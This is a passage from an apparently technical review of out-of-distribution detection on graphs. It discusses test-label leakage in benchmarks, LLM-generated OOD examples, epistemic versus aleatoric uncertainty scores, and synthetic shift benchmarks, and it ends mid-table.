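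| Labeled examples for tuning | someone has confirmed earlier cases |
| Labels of the test nodes | never |

### Withheld nodes in the training graph

In transductive training, an ordinary classifier uses the withheld nodes only indirectly, through message passing. OODGAT, Song and Wang's detector, uses them more directly because it is designed to separate inliers from outliers while it passes features between nodes.

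In principle, unlabeled nodes can reveal as much about an OOD class as labeled ones. Suppose the labeled nodes are a random sample of the ID nodes, and π is the OOD share of the unlabeled nodes. For nodes with features x, let p_in(x) be their frequency among ID nodes and p_out(x) their frequency among OOD nodes. Their frequency among unlabeled nodes, divided by their frequency among labeled nodes, is

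(1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

This ratio rises with p_out(x) / p_in(x), and ranking nodes by p_out(x) / p_in(x) gives the highest AUROC any score based on x can reach. With unlimited data, a model trained to tell unlabeled nodes from labeled ones would therefore learn the best possible ranking without any OOD labels.

With limited data, the share of OOD papers matters. It is 45% in the CoraML test, so a feature five times as common among OOD papers as among ID papers has a ratio of 0.55 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.8, while a feature equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1. If only 1% of the papers were OOD, the 2.8 would fall to 1.04, which is hard to tell from 1 with a few thousand papers. Withholding large, established classes therefore makes the unlabeled nodes far more informative than they would be if the OOD class were a new field with a handful of papers.

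Transductive access is fair when the detector sorts a fixed archive, such as the output of Song and Wang's web crawler, but not when it has to score papers that arrive after training. A library that retrains every night falls in between, because its training graph contains new papers, but usually only a few.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues consider transductive access a leak of OOD information and ran their detectors both with and without it. In the inductive setting, they delete the OOD nodes and their links during training and restore them for the test. Their own detector, GEBM, has the best average rank on every dataset in this setting. In the transductive setting, GPN and the GNN trained towards GKDE rank above it on two datasets. These ranks average over noise and structural changes as well as withheld classes, so they don't isolate the effect on leave-out-class tests.

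Fuchsgruber and colleagues attribute the change to training, which encourages the two evidential models to assign low evidence to anomalous nodes present in the graph. This explanation fits the GKDE model, which learns to assign little evidence to nodes far from any labeled node, but it fits GPN less well because GPN's loss uses only labeled nodes.

Comparing results from separate papers doesn't show how large the effect is. On CoraML, GPN's AUROC is 86.28% in Stadler and colleagues' transductive test and 88.1% in Fuchsgruber and colleagues' inductive one. On Amazon Photos, the figures are 91.98% and 87.3%. The inductive score is higher on CoraML but lower on Amazon Photos, and the two studies also used different training splits.

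The inductive design also has a flaw. Fuchsgruber and colleagues describe deleting only the OOD nodes from the training graph, which leaves the ID test nodes in it. A detector could then gain by recognising nodes that influenced its training, even if it learned nothing about classes. In a real stream of new papers, those from known classes would also be unseen during training, so a stricter test would delete every test node from the training graph.

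*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much unlabeled test nodes help, but on a related task. It audits open-set anomaly detection, in which a detector trains on normal nodes and labeled anomalies of one class and must also find anomalies of other classes. The paper's own detector, OUTPOST, gives provisional labels to the unlabeled nodes it is confident about and trains on those labels. The unlabeled nodes are the test nodes, though no method reads their true labels.

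On three graphs where the experimenters had relabeled small classes as anomalies, removing this step lowered AUROC by 3.8 to 6.5 points. On three graphs with observed fraud, removing it made no significant difference on one and raised AUROC by 0.6 and 1.0 points on the other two. Hossain and colleagues' explanation is that a relabeled class is a coherent group by construction, so confident guesses about its members are mostly right, whereas real fraud cases may not form such a group. Leave-out-class tests also use existing classes, so they may likewise overstate the value of unlabeled nodes.

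Part of the benefit on the relabeled graphs came from using the test labels to choose the best training epoch. When the epoch was chosen on validation nodes, removing provisional labeling and a smaller related component lowered performance on Photo by 1.5 points instead of 3.8, and that drop was no longer statistically significant.

### Labeled examples of the withheld classes

Outlier exposure trains the detector on real nodes labeled as OOD. A fraud team with confirmed past cases can do this, but it mainly wants to know whether the detector will catch new kinds of fraud. The exposure examples and test nodes therefore have to come from different OOD classes.

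In their study of synthetic OOD examples, Xu and colleagues retain two of PubMed's three classes, so any real OOD examples from the graph must come from the same class as the OOD test nodes. The 88.5% that GNNSafe++ reaches on this test therefore measures how well it recognises a class it has already seen, which is close to ordinary classification.

Hossain and colleagues train on 50 anomalies from one class and put all anomalies from the other classes in the test set, with each class taking a turn as the known one. On the arXiv citation graph, the best of their three detectors reaches only 63.0% over all test anomalies, so training on examples of one small subject doesn't make the other anomalies easy to find. When they score only the unseen classes, the best detector changes on two of four graphs.

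### Class names and pretrained models

The name of a withheld class can replace examples if the detector includes a model trained on large amounts of text. In *GLIP-OOD*, Xu and colleagues use a pretrained graph model that turns a node and its surroundings into a list of numbers. A text model does the same for sentences such as "This paper belongs to theory". The detector compares the node with every class name, rescales the similarities so that they add up to 1, and uses this score:

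score = 1 − total similarity to the ID names

If a paper's similarities are 0.2 and 0.1 for two ID names and 0.7 for an OOD name, its score is 0.7. Without any OOD name, the similarities to the ID names would add up to 1 for every paper, so the detector would need another rule, such as MSP over the ID names.

When Xu and colleagues don't supply the real OOD names, they use GPT-4o-mini, a large language model (LLM), to generate substitutes. It processes 80 or 120 unlabeled nodes per graph and proposes a category for each node that fits no ID class. The table compares the generated names with the real ones and with SBERT, a pretrained text model that ignores links. All figures are AUROC in percent.

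| Graph | Best trained GNN detector | SBERT, ID names only | SBERT, all names | Graph model, invented names | Graph model, all real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.18 | 73.81 | 85.11 | 75.73 | 88.10 |
| CiteSeer | 78.36 | 68.23 | 86.62 | 79.63 | 87.45 |
| Ele-Computers | 74.38 | 60.45 | 77.12 | 72.65 | 87.42 |
| WikiCS | 89.58 | 66.22 | 88.10 | 82.04 | 92.82 |

Adding the real OOD names raises SBERT's AUROC by 11 to 22 points, although the scoring rule also changes. On CiteSeer, SBERT then beats every trained GNN detector without using citations or labeled papers. When invented names replace the real ones, the graph model loses 8 to 15 points. The graph model still beats the best trained detector on CiteSeer but falls behind on the other three graphs.

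A detector can realistically know the names of the left-out classes when a library follows a published subject scheme and collects only part of it. Nobody can name a field that doesn't exist yet, so the results with invented names are the ones that apply to detecting new fields. Even these results rely on transductive access, since the LLM reads unlabeled nodes from the test graph.

In their study of synthetic OOD examples, Xu and colleagues use the LLM to produce training examples instead of names. Their framework, GOE-LLM, has two versions:

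- **Identifier:** the LLM receives the ID class names and 200 random unlabeled nodes, and answers "none" for nodes that fit no class. Those nodes become the OOD examples.
- **Generator:** the LLM receives the real names of the withheld classes and writes ten titles and abstracts for each. These become additional OOD nodes.

The next table gives AUROC in percent. The last column is for the LLM's yes-or-no answers on the test nodes, without a GNN. Xu and colleagues report these as accuracy, which equals AUROC for yes-or-no answers here because the test set has 500 ID and 500 OOD nodes.

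| Graph | Best without OOD examples | Identifier | Generator | GNNSafe++, real examples | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.11 | 92.64 | 92.21 | 93.71 | 71.90 |
| CiteSeer | 77.57 | 81.07 | 79.56 | 81.80 | 72.60 |
| PubMed | 66.27 | 89.85 | 79.08 | 88.52 | 84.10 |
| WikiCS | 89.15 | 90.14 | 90.02 | 90.48 | 74.70 |

The identifier gains the most on PubMed, nearly 24 points. The LLM alone beats the best GNN detector there by 18 points, so most of the improvement probably comes from what the LLM had learned about diabetes research before the experiment. On the other three graphs, the LLM alone does worse than the best GNN detector, but its imperfect labels still improve the GNN by 1 to 4 points.

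Once the generator has the class name, it needs to produce very little text to improve detection. On PubMed, GNNSafe's AUROC rises from 59.5% without OOD examples to 66.9% with two generated abstracts, 79.1% with ten and 80.4% with twenty. As Xu and colleagues say, GOE-LLM uses no real OOD nodes, but its generator does use the identity of the withheld class.

The identifier may also label part of the test set. In this test, Cora has about 2,630 unlabeled papers, and 1,000 of them are in the test set. If the 200 papers are a random sample of the unlabeled ones, about 76 of them are in the test set. *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* describes a method that labels test nodes deliberately. GPT-4o looks for OOD nodes in the test set, and a GNN trains on the nodes it flags. On Cora, the GNN detects 95.7% of the OOD papers, compared with 62.9% for GNNSafe,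 which trains without flagged nodes.

Humans don't label the test papers in this procedure, so it is fair for an archive whose owner can pay for the LLM. The result doesn't predict how the trained GNN would do on papers that the LLM has never checked. The method also has two prompts, one for OOD classes far from the ID classes and one for near ones. A user can judge from the names of the ID classes how much of a subject those classes cover, but not whether future classes will be near or far.

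It is harder to keep the withheld classes out of pretraining than to hide their names or labels. Xu and colleagues chose graphs that were not in the pretraining data of *GLIP-OOD*'s graph model, but the text models may still have been trained on the same subjects. WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles, and Cora's seven fields are all well-established topics. The GNN baselines in both studies also receive features from a pretrained text model, so even a detector that is never given an OOD name uses features that carry some information about the withheld subjects.

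A user can fairly rely on that knowledge for subjects that existed when the text model was trained. The model might be able to answer "none" without it, given a good description of the ID classes. Testing this would require papers from a field that appeared after the model's training data ended.

### OOD nodes in the validation set

Both of these studies by Xu and colleagues use a validation set of 10 ID nodes per retained class and an equal number of real OOD nodes. The study of synthetic examples uses this set to decide when to stop training and to choose the exposure weight. The detectors listed as having no OOD exposure therefore still depend on labeled OOD nodes.

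On PubMed, the validation set contains 20 real OOD articles, twice as many as the ten abstracts the generator writes for training. The stopping rule would be unusable without confirmed OOD examples, but if a user had 20, the natural baseline would be a detector that trains on some of them.

Even a few labeled OOD validation nodes can make a large difference. On CoraML under normal noise, the energy score has an AUROC of 0.32%. A few examples would show that its ranking is backwards, and a user could reverse it. Fine adjustments are much less reliable, because with 20 nodes in each group, an AUROC near 66% has a sampling error of about 9 points.

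Deciding when to stop training doesn't require OOD nodes. Fuchsgruber and colleagues stop when the classification loss on validation nodes no longer improves, which requires only ID labels in a leave-out-class test. This rule may miss the epoch with the best detection, but a user would have the same problem.

### Choosing an epoch with the test labels

Test-label selection goes further by using the same nodes to choose a model and report its score. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 80% at every epoch, and measurements vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 independent measurements averages 81.5%, and the best of 100 averages 82.5%. Scores from successive epochs are correlated, so the inflation in a real run is usually smaller than it would be with independent measurements.

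Hossain and colleagues measured the effect by scoring every run twice, once at the epoch with the highest AUROC on the test set and once at the epoch with the highest AUROC on a validation set of normal nodes and known-class anomalies. They compared OUTPOST with two published detectors, DEMO and NSReg, using the same splits and ten random seeds. They registered 40 predictions before the relevant runs, and the results confirmed 17 and falsified 12.

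Each cell gives AUROC in percent, first for the epoch with the best test result and then for the epoch chosen on validation nodes. The first four graphs have relabeled classes, and the last three have observed fraud.

| Graph | DEMO | NSReg | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 88.8 / 77.4 | 87.6 / 79.3 | 87.0 / 79.1 |
| Computers | 77.8 / 72.7 | 83.7 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 77.1 |
| CS | 96.5 / 90.1 | 97.0 / 92.9 | 98.4 / 93.9 |
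| arXiv | 61.8 / 60.4 | 65.3 / 63.0 | 62.3 / 60.6 |
| Yelp | 73.1 / 72.5 | 73.9 / 72.5 | 74.5 / 74.3 |
| Amazon | 95.6 / 95.1 | 95.9 / 95.4 | 95.3 / 94.2 |
| T-Finance | 91.6 / 90.3 | 92.4 / 91.6 | 90.9 / 89.5 |

Choosing the epoch on the test set adds 4.5 to 8.0 points for OUTPOST on the three small graphs with relabeled classes and 0.2 to 1.4 points on the fraud graphs. It adds as much as 11.4 points for DEMO on Photo. Only OUTPOST could run on an eighth graph, where the gain is 2.0 points.

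Switching from the best test epoch to the validation rule changes the leader on two of the seven graphs in the table, from DEMO to NSReg on Photo and from OUTPOST to NSReg on Computers. On Computers, OUTPOST is ahead of NSReg by 1.4 points at the best test epoch, which is a significant difference. With the validation rule it is behind by 1.4 points, which isn't significant. The Computers results thus cast doubt on OUTPOST's lead without showing that NSReg is better.

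Hossain and colleagues attribute the size of the gain to where the anomalies come from rather than to graph size. They cite arXiv, where the classes are relabeled and OUTPOST gains only 1.7 points. But arXiv is also much larger than the three small graphs, so graph size could explain its small gain equally well.

Each fraud graph also has a single anomaly class, so the validation anomalies are of the same kind as the test anomalies and should be a good guide to the best epoch. On the relabeled graphs, the validation anomalies come from one class, while the test covers several. When Hossain and colleagues scored only unseen classes on Photo, the gain from test-label selection rose to 17.8 points. They acknowledge that three fraud graphs are too few to separate the effect of where the labels come from from the effects of other properties the graphs share.

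A validation set doesn't make every choice reliable either. Hossain and colleagues tuned settings with three seeds and treated any validation difference above 0.2 points as real, but the standard error of such a difference was 0.4 to 0.8 points. When they retested three of the chosen settings with ten seeds, only one kept its advantage.

### Separating better models from lucky scores

Selecting a model using test labels might also find one that really is better. Lu and Yan (2026) studied this in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* for whole-graph anomaly detection, using detectors trained only on normal graphs. They ran the 12 detectors from the UB-GOLD benchmark on nine datasets and saved checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training).

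Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC raised the average by 5.12 points over the final checkpoint (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24). The gain was 4.13 points over the checkpoint with the lowest average score on held-out normal graphs, which can be chosen without anomaly labels. Where the anomalies came from a different dataset than the normal graphs, choosing by test AUROC added 9.84 points over the final checkpoint.

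To find the source of the gain, Lu and Yan split the test graphs in half on eight of the datasets. A checkpoint chosen with the labels of one half scored 2.86 points above the final checkpoint on the other half. Choosing the checkpoint on the same half used for the reported score added another 3.64 points. About 56% of the 6.50-point gain therefore came from selecting and reporting on the same graphs. The rest was a real improvement, but a user would need labeled anomalies to obtain it.

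In a second check, Lu and Yan used the test labels to choose an epoch in one training run, then used the same epoch in a run with another random seed. It outperformed that run's final checkpoint by 2.55 points. Some epochs are therefore better across runs, and a rule that found them without anomaly labels would be useful.

The checkpoint selection rule affected the ranking less than in Hossain and colleagues' audit. SIGNET and CVTGAD were the top two detectors under every rule, although they swapped places, and the order below them changed more.

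Lu and Yan also read the released code and found that all 12 UB-GOLD detectors choose checkpoints by test AUROC. The benchmark's paper discloses that its hyperparameters were tuned on the test set and calls its results upper bounds, but doesn't mention the choice of checkpoint. Of 14 other code bases, eight use test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters, five don't, and one is unclear. Lu and Yan don't claim that the published numbers came from this code or that anyone intended to mislead.

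### What carries over to leave-out-class tests

Hossain and colleagues' relabeled graphs are the closest match, since Photo, Computers, CS and arXiv also appear in leave-out-class benchmarks. But Hossain and colleagues train their detectors directly to separate normal nodes from anomalies, whereas most leave-out-class detectors compute their scores from a classifier trained on the retained classes. That classifier's detection performance can still change from epoch to epoch, but not necessarily by as much.

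Leave-out-class tests also tend to have more OOD nodes. Hossain and colleagues relabel only classes with at most 5% of the nodes, while almost half of the roughly 2,400 papers in Stadler and colleagues' CoraML test are OOD. An AUROC near 86% on that many papers has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so chance affects it less than it would in a test with 180 OOD nodes, such as the one on Chameleon.

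Lu and Yan's split test is closer to Xu and colleagues' studies, which use separate labeled nodes from the same withheld classes as OOD validation nodes to guide the selection. The 2.86-point gain suggests that such labels can help even when the test data are kept separate, though it was measured on whole graphs and may differ for nodes.

Neither audit examined released code for leave-out-class node classification, so the count of eight in 14 doesn't apply to it. Xu and colleagues describe separate validation and test nodes, and Fuchsgruber and colleagues describe stopping on validation loss. Neither method, as described, selects checkpoints using test labels, but a reader would need the code and training logs to confirm which checkpoint produced each published score.

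## Whether a good detection score shows good uncertainty

Even when nobody has used test labels to select a model, its AUROC supports less than researchers often infer from it. Many papers treat a high AUROC as evidence that a model estimates its epistemic uncertainty well. The inference has four steps:

1. A model knows less about OOD nodes than about ID nodes.
2. Epistemic uncertainty measures what the model doesn't know.
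3. A good epistemic score is therefore higher for OOD nodes, which gives a high AUROC.
4. A high AUROC therefore shows that a score measures epistemic uncertainty well.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because other quantities can also be higher for OOD nodes. On CoraML, a word count separates papers with Bernoulli noise from real papers almost perfectly, but it doesn't estimate any model's lack of knowledge.

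Step 1 has exceptions. GPN can often classify a paper with scrambled words correctly from its neighbours, although the test counts that paper as OOD. An ID paper with an odd abstract and no citations may give the model much less evidence.

Step 2 depends on what kind of data would reduce the uncertainty. More papers from the known fields wouldn't help a classifier label a neuroscience paper. So a score that measures how much the model could still learn about the known fields can be low for a neuroscience paper and still be correct.

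### Total, aleatoric and epistemic scores compared

In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues tested step 3 by scoring the same nodes with three kinds of uncertainty. Their definitions apply to any model that gives a node several possible lists of class probabilities, such as one list from each network in an ensemble or a Dirichlet distribution over lists. If θ is one such list and H is entropy, then

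total uncertainty = H(average of θ)

aleatoric uncertainty = average of H(θ)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Suppose two networks give a paper probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so total uncertainty is 0.693. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, which leaves 0.368 as epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had given (0.5, 0.5), total uncertainty would still be 0.693, but all of it would be aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense measures how much the networks' predictions disagree.

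The table gives AUROC (in percent) on PubMed for five of their nine evidential models. Each cell gives the aleatoric score, then the epistemic score. LOP-GPN averages neighbours' Dirichlet distributions, CUQ-GCN runs a graph convolutional network (GCN) before it estimates densities, and S-BGCN-T-K is the version of Zhao and colleagues' detector with a teacher network.

| Model | Withheld class | Bernoulli noise | Normal noise |
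|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 73.0 / 76.9 | 59.3 / 63.8 | 56.0 / 64.2 |
| GPN with a penalty on differences in evidence | 77.1 / 85.7 | 57.9 / 61.5 | 56.9 / 62.1 |
| LOP-GPN | 78.1 / 65.1 | 44.6 / 68.9 | 58.8 / 76.7 |
| CUQ-GCN | 71.7 / 59.1 | 61.3 / 55.4 | 85.8 / 94.5 |
| S-BGCN-T-K | 61.1 / 50.7 | 67.7 / 30.8 | 0.6 / 100.0 |

Aleatoric or total uncertainty detects the withheld class best in six of the nine models and Bernoulli noise best in five. Epistemic uncertainty detects normal noise best in all nine.

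S-BGCN-T-K is the clearest example of the problem with step 4. The AUROC of its epistemic score is perfect under normal noise, close to chance on the withheld class and well below chance under Bernoulli noise. If AUROC measured the quality of epistemic uncertainty, the same model's estimate would have to be excellent, useless and misleading on the same graph.

AUROC also ignores the size of the estimates, because it depends only on how they rank the nodes. On PubMed, GPN's average epistemic uncertainty is 0.000005 and LOP-GPN's is 0.181, more than 30,000 times as large, yet GPN's epistemic score detects the withheld class better.

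### Why earlier studies favoured epistemic scores

Stadler et al. and Hart et al. both concluded that epistemic uncertainty is better for OOD detection. Their tables support this mainly for GPN. In Stadler et al.'s main leave-out-class results, GPN's epistemic score beats its aleatoric score on all three graphs, but the epistemic score wins in only 4 of the 14 comparisons for other methods.

The newer results show a similar split. On the eight graphs that Meneghini and colleagues tested, epistemic uncertainty detects withheld classes best in 18 of 24 comparisons for GPN and its two variants with Hart and colleagues' penalties. It is never best in the 45 comparisons for the other six models, leaving out two models that classified almost no arXiv papers correctly. The studies largely agree about GPN, including on one exception, CiteSeer, where its aleatoric score beats its epistemic score in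 both Hart and colleagues' table and the newer one.

A difference in definition explains part of the remaining disagreement. The two earlier studies use −α₀, the negative of a node's total Dirichlet evidence, whereas Meneghini and colleagues use the disagreement between probability lists. For a single Dirichlet distribution over C classes with plenty of evidence for each class,

epistemic uncertainty ≈ (C − 1) / (2(α₀ + 1))

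so both definitions usually rank nodes alike. They can still differ when two totals are close. Parameters of (20, 1, 1) have the lower total, 22, but an epistemic uncertainty of 0.038. Parameters of (8, 8, 8) total 24 and have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.041.

The definition matters more for Zhao and colleagues' detector, because Meneghini and colleagues' epistemic score for it includes variation between 100 predictions, each made with a random set of the network's units switched off. On PubMed, S-BGCN-K gets 50.0% with this score, while Hart and colleagues report 74.5% for a similar model scored by total evidence. The two studies trained their models separately, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

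Other designs also show that no type of uncertainty is always best. Tolloso and Bacciu suggest, based on their credal model CredalLJ, that the most reliable signal may shift from epistemic to aleatoric as graphs grow. Their ordinary ensemble shows the opposite pattern. Its aleatoric score is far better than its epistemic score on the small Chameleon graph, but worse on the large ArXiv and Patents graphs.

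### Testing whether uncertainty shrinks

Meneghini and colleagues propose testing epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it shrinks as the model gets more information, which is its defining property. When examples are independent, an experimenter can provide more information by collecting more of them. But adding nodes to a graph also changes the existing nodes' surroundings, so a larger graph doesn't always provide more information about the same process.

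Meneghini and colleagues use projective generators so that any part of a larger graph follows the same distribution as a graph generated at that part's size. A generator that links every pair of n nodes with probability 10/n doesn't have this property. It gives each node about 10 links at any size, so the probability of a link is 2% in a graph of 500 nodes and 0.1% in one of 10,000. The first 500 nodes of the larger graph would therefore have only about half a link each among themselves, compared with about 10 in a graph generated with 500 nodes.

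In their first generator, every node has a hidden position between 0 and 1, and two nodes link with probability exp(−15 × distance). The second divides the positions into seven blocks, with many more links inside blocks than between them. Each node's label, one of seven classes, and its 12 noisy features depend on its position. Each generator produces 20 sequences of six nested graphs, which grow from 500 to 10,000 nodes. Training uses labels for 5% of the nodes, so the number of labels grows from 25 to 500.

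A model passes if, as the graph grows, its average epistemic uncertainty never rises in expectation and falls at some point, and its predictions converge to the best possible class probabilities.

The training loss prevents GPN from meeting the second condition, even with unlimited data. The loss includes a term, weighted by λ, that rewards spread-out Dirichlet distributions. If p_c is the true probability of class c, the best Dirichlet parameters under this loss are

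α_c = 1 + p_c / λ

and their total is C + 1/λ. With seven classes and the λ of 0.001 used in the experiment, the total is 1,007 however many nodes the graph has. Raising λ to 0.01 would reduce it to 107 without any change in the data. The model's developer therefore sets the amount of uncertainty that remains. Meneghini and colleagues prove that LOP-GPN and the CUQ models have the same limitation.

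In the experiment with distance-based links, epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant for GPN, its variants and the CUQ models. It fell for both versions of Zhao and colleagues' detector but remained well above zero. Training problems may explain some of the flat results, since GPN averaged only 55.5% accuracy on these graphs and one of its variants got 15.8%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing. But the formula predicts a flat result for GPN even when training succeeds.

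### Ensembles trained on resampled graphs

As an alternative, Meneghini and colleagues train ensembles on resampled versions of the graph. To set the probability of a link between nodes i and j, they find the 20 nodes most similar to i and calculate the share that link to j. They repeat this with i and j swapped and average the two shares. They then draw the link with that probability, leaving features and labels unchanged. They make 25 such graphs and train four networks on each, so disagreement among the 100 networks reflects both the choice of graph and the randomness of training.

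The ensembles used one of three types of GNN: a GCN, APPNP, which spreads predictions by PageRank, and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Between 500 and 10,000 nodes, epistemic uncertainty changed as follows:

| Type of GNN in the ensemble | Links by distance | Links by block |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | −94% | −94% |
| APPNP | −91% | −92% |
| GAT | −61% | −34%, with a rise along the way |

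Ordinary ensembles of 10 networks, all trained on the original graph, showed no consistent fall.

The comparison favours resampling because, on these synthetic graphs, the method measures similarity by the nodes' hidden positions, which a real user wouldn't know. The resampled graphs may give the networks information that the ordinary ensembles lack. With distance-based links, the GAT ensemble averages 93.1% accuracy with resampling and 73.1% without it. Some of the fall in uncertainty could come from this extra information.

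Shrinking uncertainty also doesn't guarantee good detection. A score of 1/n for every node would shrink to zero as the graph grew, but every pair of nodes would tie, so its AUROC would be 50%.

On real graphs, the resampled ensembles were generally worse detectors than ordinary ensembles. On six of the eight graphs, their epistemic scores had a lower AUROC for withheld classes in 14 of 18 comparisons and a higher one in three. The count excludes Coauthor CS and Coauthor Physics because the table lists the same nine entries for ordinary ensembles on both graphs, probably through a copying error.

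This doesn't show that better epistemic uncertainty makes detection worse. Resampling distorts real graphs, where the method has to judge similarity by shared neighbours. On CoraML, resampling lowers the share of links within a class from 79% to 60%. Nobody can yet run the growth test on these graphs, because there is no known process for generating larger versions of them.

### Uncertainty about the label

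Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that neither uncertainty scores nor distance scores directly measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Uncertainty scores measure how unsure a classifier is about which known class to assign, and distance scores measure how far the classifier's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training data. The paper's evidence comes from images rather than graphs.

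Some ordinary ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about their labels. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores distinguished these pictures from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did no better than chance at detecting a class of striped textures, which the classifiers labeled as confidently as familiar pictures.

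Distance scores, by contrast, fail because only some of a representation's many dimensions separate ID images from a given kind of OOD image. Restricting the distance to the most useful dimensions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required OOD examples. The best dimensions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty wouldn't solve out-of-distribution detection. With unlimited data from the known classes, a model would become certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty would disappear, but unfamiliar inputs would remain. They tested this with a classifier that represents uncertainty about its last-layer weights, using airplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a classifier with fixed weights.

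The argument is weaker for models flexible enough to stay uncertain about inputs far from the training data. A Gaussian process, for example, can remain as uncertain about a distant point as it was before training, however many examples it gets elsewhere. Uncertainty can also shrink everywhere without affecting AUROC, as long as it stays higher for OOD inputs. Meneghini and colleagues' test doesn't require uncertainty to vanish for new classes either, because it averages only over nodes from the process that generated the training data.

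*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes precise the mismatch between OOD detection and epistemic uncertainty. AUROC is highest for a score that ranks inputs by how common they are among OOD examples relative to ID examples, a ratio that doesn't involve class labels. Common epistemic scores instead estimate regret, which is how much higher a model's expected error is than that of the best possible predictor.

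They measured regret on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 pictures with about 50 human labels each, and ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well they identified it. This ranking's correlation with the ranking by OOD detection was 0.18 for similar OOD pictures and 0.04 for very different ones. Random variation is unlikely to explain these low correlations, because regret rankings from different training runs had a correlation of 0.93. On a dataset of faces labeled by age, however, the correlations with OOD detection were 0.64 and 0.47, so the two tasks sometimes favour similar methods.

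### An ambiguous ID paper and a confident mistake

The same mismatch can occur in a citation graph. Suppose an experimenter trains GPN on two fields, neural networks and probabilistic methods, and withholds a third, reinforcement learning. The average for each paper puts half the weight on the paper itself and a quarter on each of two neighbours.

Paper A is an ID paper about Bayesian neural networks. Its words give pseudo-counts of (10, 10), and it cites one paper from each field, with counts of (40, 0) and (0, 40). Paper B is an OOD paper that trains a neural network by reinforcement learning. The encoder discards the word "policy", which doesn't help separate the two known fields, so B's remaining words give counts of (40, 0). Both papers it cites are about neural networks and also have counts of (40, 0).

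| | Paper A (ID) | Paper B (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged pseudo-counts | 15, 15 | 40, 0 |
| Dirichlet parameters | 16, 16 | 41, 1 |
| Highest class probability | 50% | 98% |
| Total evidence | 32 | 42 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.015 | 0.010 |

Every score in the table wrongly rates A as more unfamiliar than B. But if papers like A are split evenly between the two labels, the prediction for A can still be ideal, since no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on them. The mistake about B comes from the encoder, and more papers from the two known fields wouldn't correct it.

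A detector that used B's original words might detect "policy". B's total would also be lower if B cited other reinforcement-learning papers that had little evidence for either field. Such citations are common in homophilic graphs, so detectors can get high AUROCs on those graphs despite cases like B.

### Using a score without knowing what it measures

One reply is that a detector can be useful whether its score measures ignorance, ambiguity or an unusual pattern of citations. A librarian who wants papers from new fields at the top of a list needs only a good ranking, and a high AUROC on similar withheld fields is direct evidence of one. The image results offer some support. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found that methods that did well on similar OOD pictures usually did well on very different ones too, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings.

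A good detection score is a reason to choose a method only for tasks that resemble the test. On PubMed, S-BGCN-T-K's epistemic score detects normal noise perfectly but does no better than chance at finding the withheld class.

A librarian might also use the score to decide which papers to label next, assuming that labeling the most uncertain papers would improve the model most. Paplhám and colleagues tested a related assumption on seven image datasets with several labels per picture. On the five datasets where regret rankings were stable between training runs, the median correlation between how methods ranked at OOD detection and how they ranked at choosing what to label was −0.21. Even choosing the pictures with the highest true regret was usually no better than choosing at random, because a model can be badly wrong about a rare picture whose label would improve few other predictions. They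 conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty score is meant to support.

The meaning of a score also affects how to maintain a detector. If a library retrains its model as the collection grows, a well-behaved epistemic score should fall for papers from the known fields. A 94% drop would take a paper's score from 0.05 to 0.003. If scores for papers from new fields also fell, a fixed threshold of 0.02 could miss papers that the detector still ranked correctly, so the library would have to reset the threshold after each retraining.

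## Tests that change one thing at a time, and tests closer to use

It is easiest to tell which changes a detector responds to when the ID and OOD nodes in a graph differ in only one known way. Withheld fields don't meet this condition, because each has its own vocabulary, citation habits and size. A generated graph can meet it, but may not resemble any real data. Other tests imitate changes that happen in use, such as new papers arriving each year, but in these tests several things change together.

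### Three changes on generated graphs

The November 2026 version of Cai and colleagues' survey includes a node benchmark made of generated graphs. Each graph has 1,200 nodes in three equal classes, with 16 features and about 12 links per node. A node's features are the sum of three parts:

- a class part of length 3, which points in a different direction for each class;
- a role part of +1 or −1 along another direction, chosen at random for each node;
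- noise with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 1 in all others.

To vary homophily, Cai and colleagues give each node about 2, 4 or 8 neighbours of its own class. The middle value is neutral, because random linking would produce it. In the main comparison, they pick half of the test nodes at random as OOD and apply one of three changes:

- The feature shift turns the noise by 45°, so that it is widest in a new direction. It changes neither the length of a node's features nor which class they indicate.
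- The structural shift rewires links so that OOD nodes have more neighbours with their own role. Features, the number of links per node and the number of links between any two classes stay the same.
- The new-class shift turns the class part by 60°, towards a direction that no known class uses.

The eight detectors are MSP, energy, GNNSafe, NODESAFE, GPN, DeGEM, TIDE (from *What Information Matters?*) and GOLD, which trains on OOD examples it generates. All eight train on separate graphs that don't contain the OOD test nodes.

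Every average AUROC lies between 48.9% and 51.5% on the feature shift, the structural shift and their combination, and between 45.1% and 63.6% on new classes. The table gives new-class results for three detectors, in percent. "Accepted" is the share of OOD nodes that a detector classifies as ID at a threshold that keeps at least 95% of ID nodes.

| Detector | AUROC, neutral | Accepted, neutral | AUROC, homophilic | Accepted, homophilic |
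|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 59.9 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GNNSafe | 57.5 | 92.7 | 58.6 | 90.4 |
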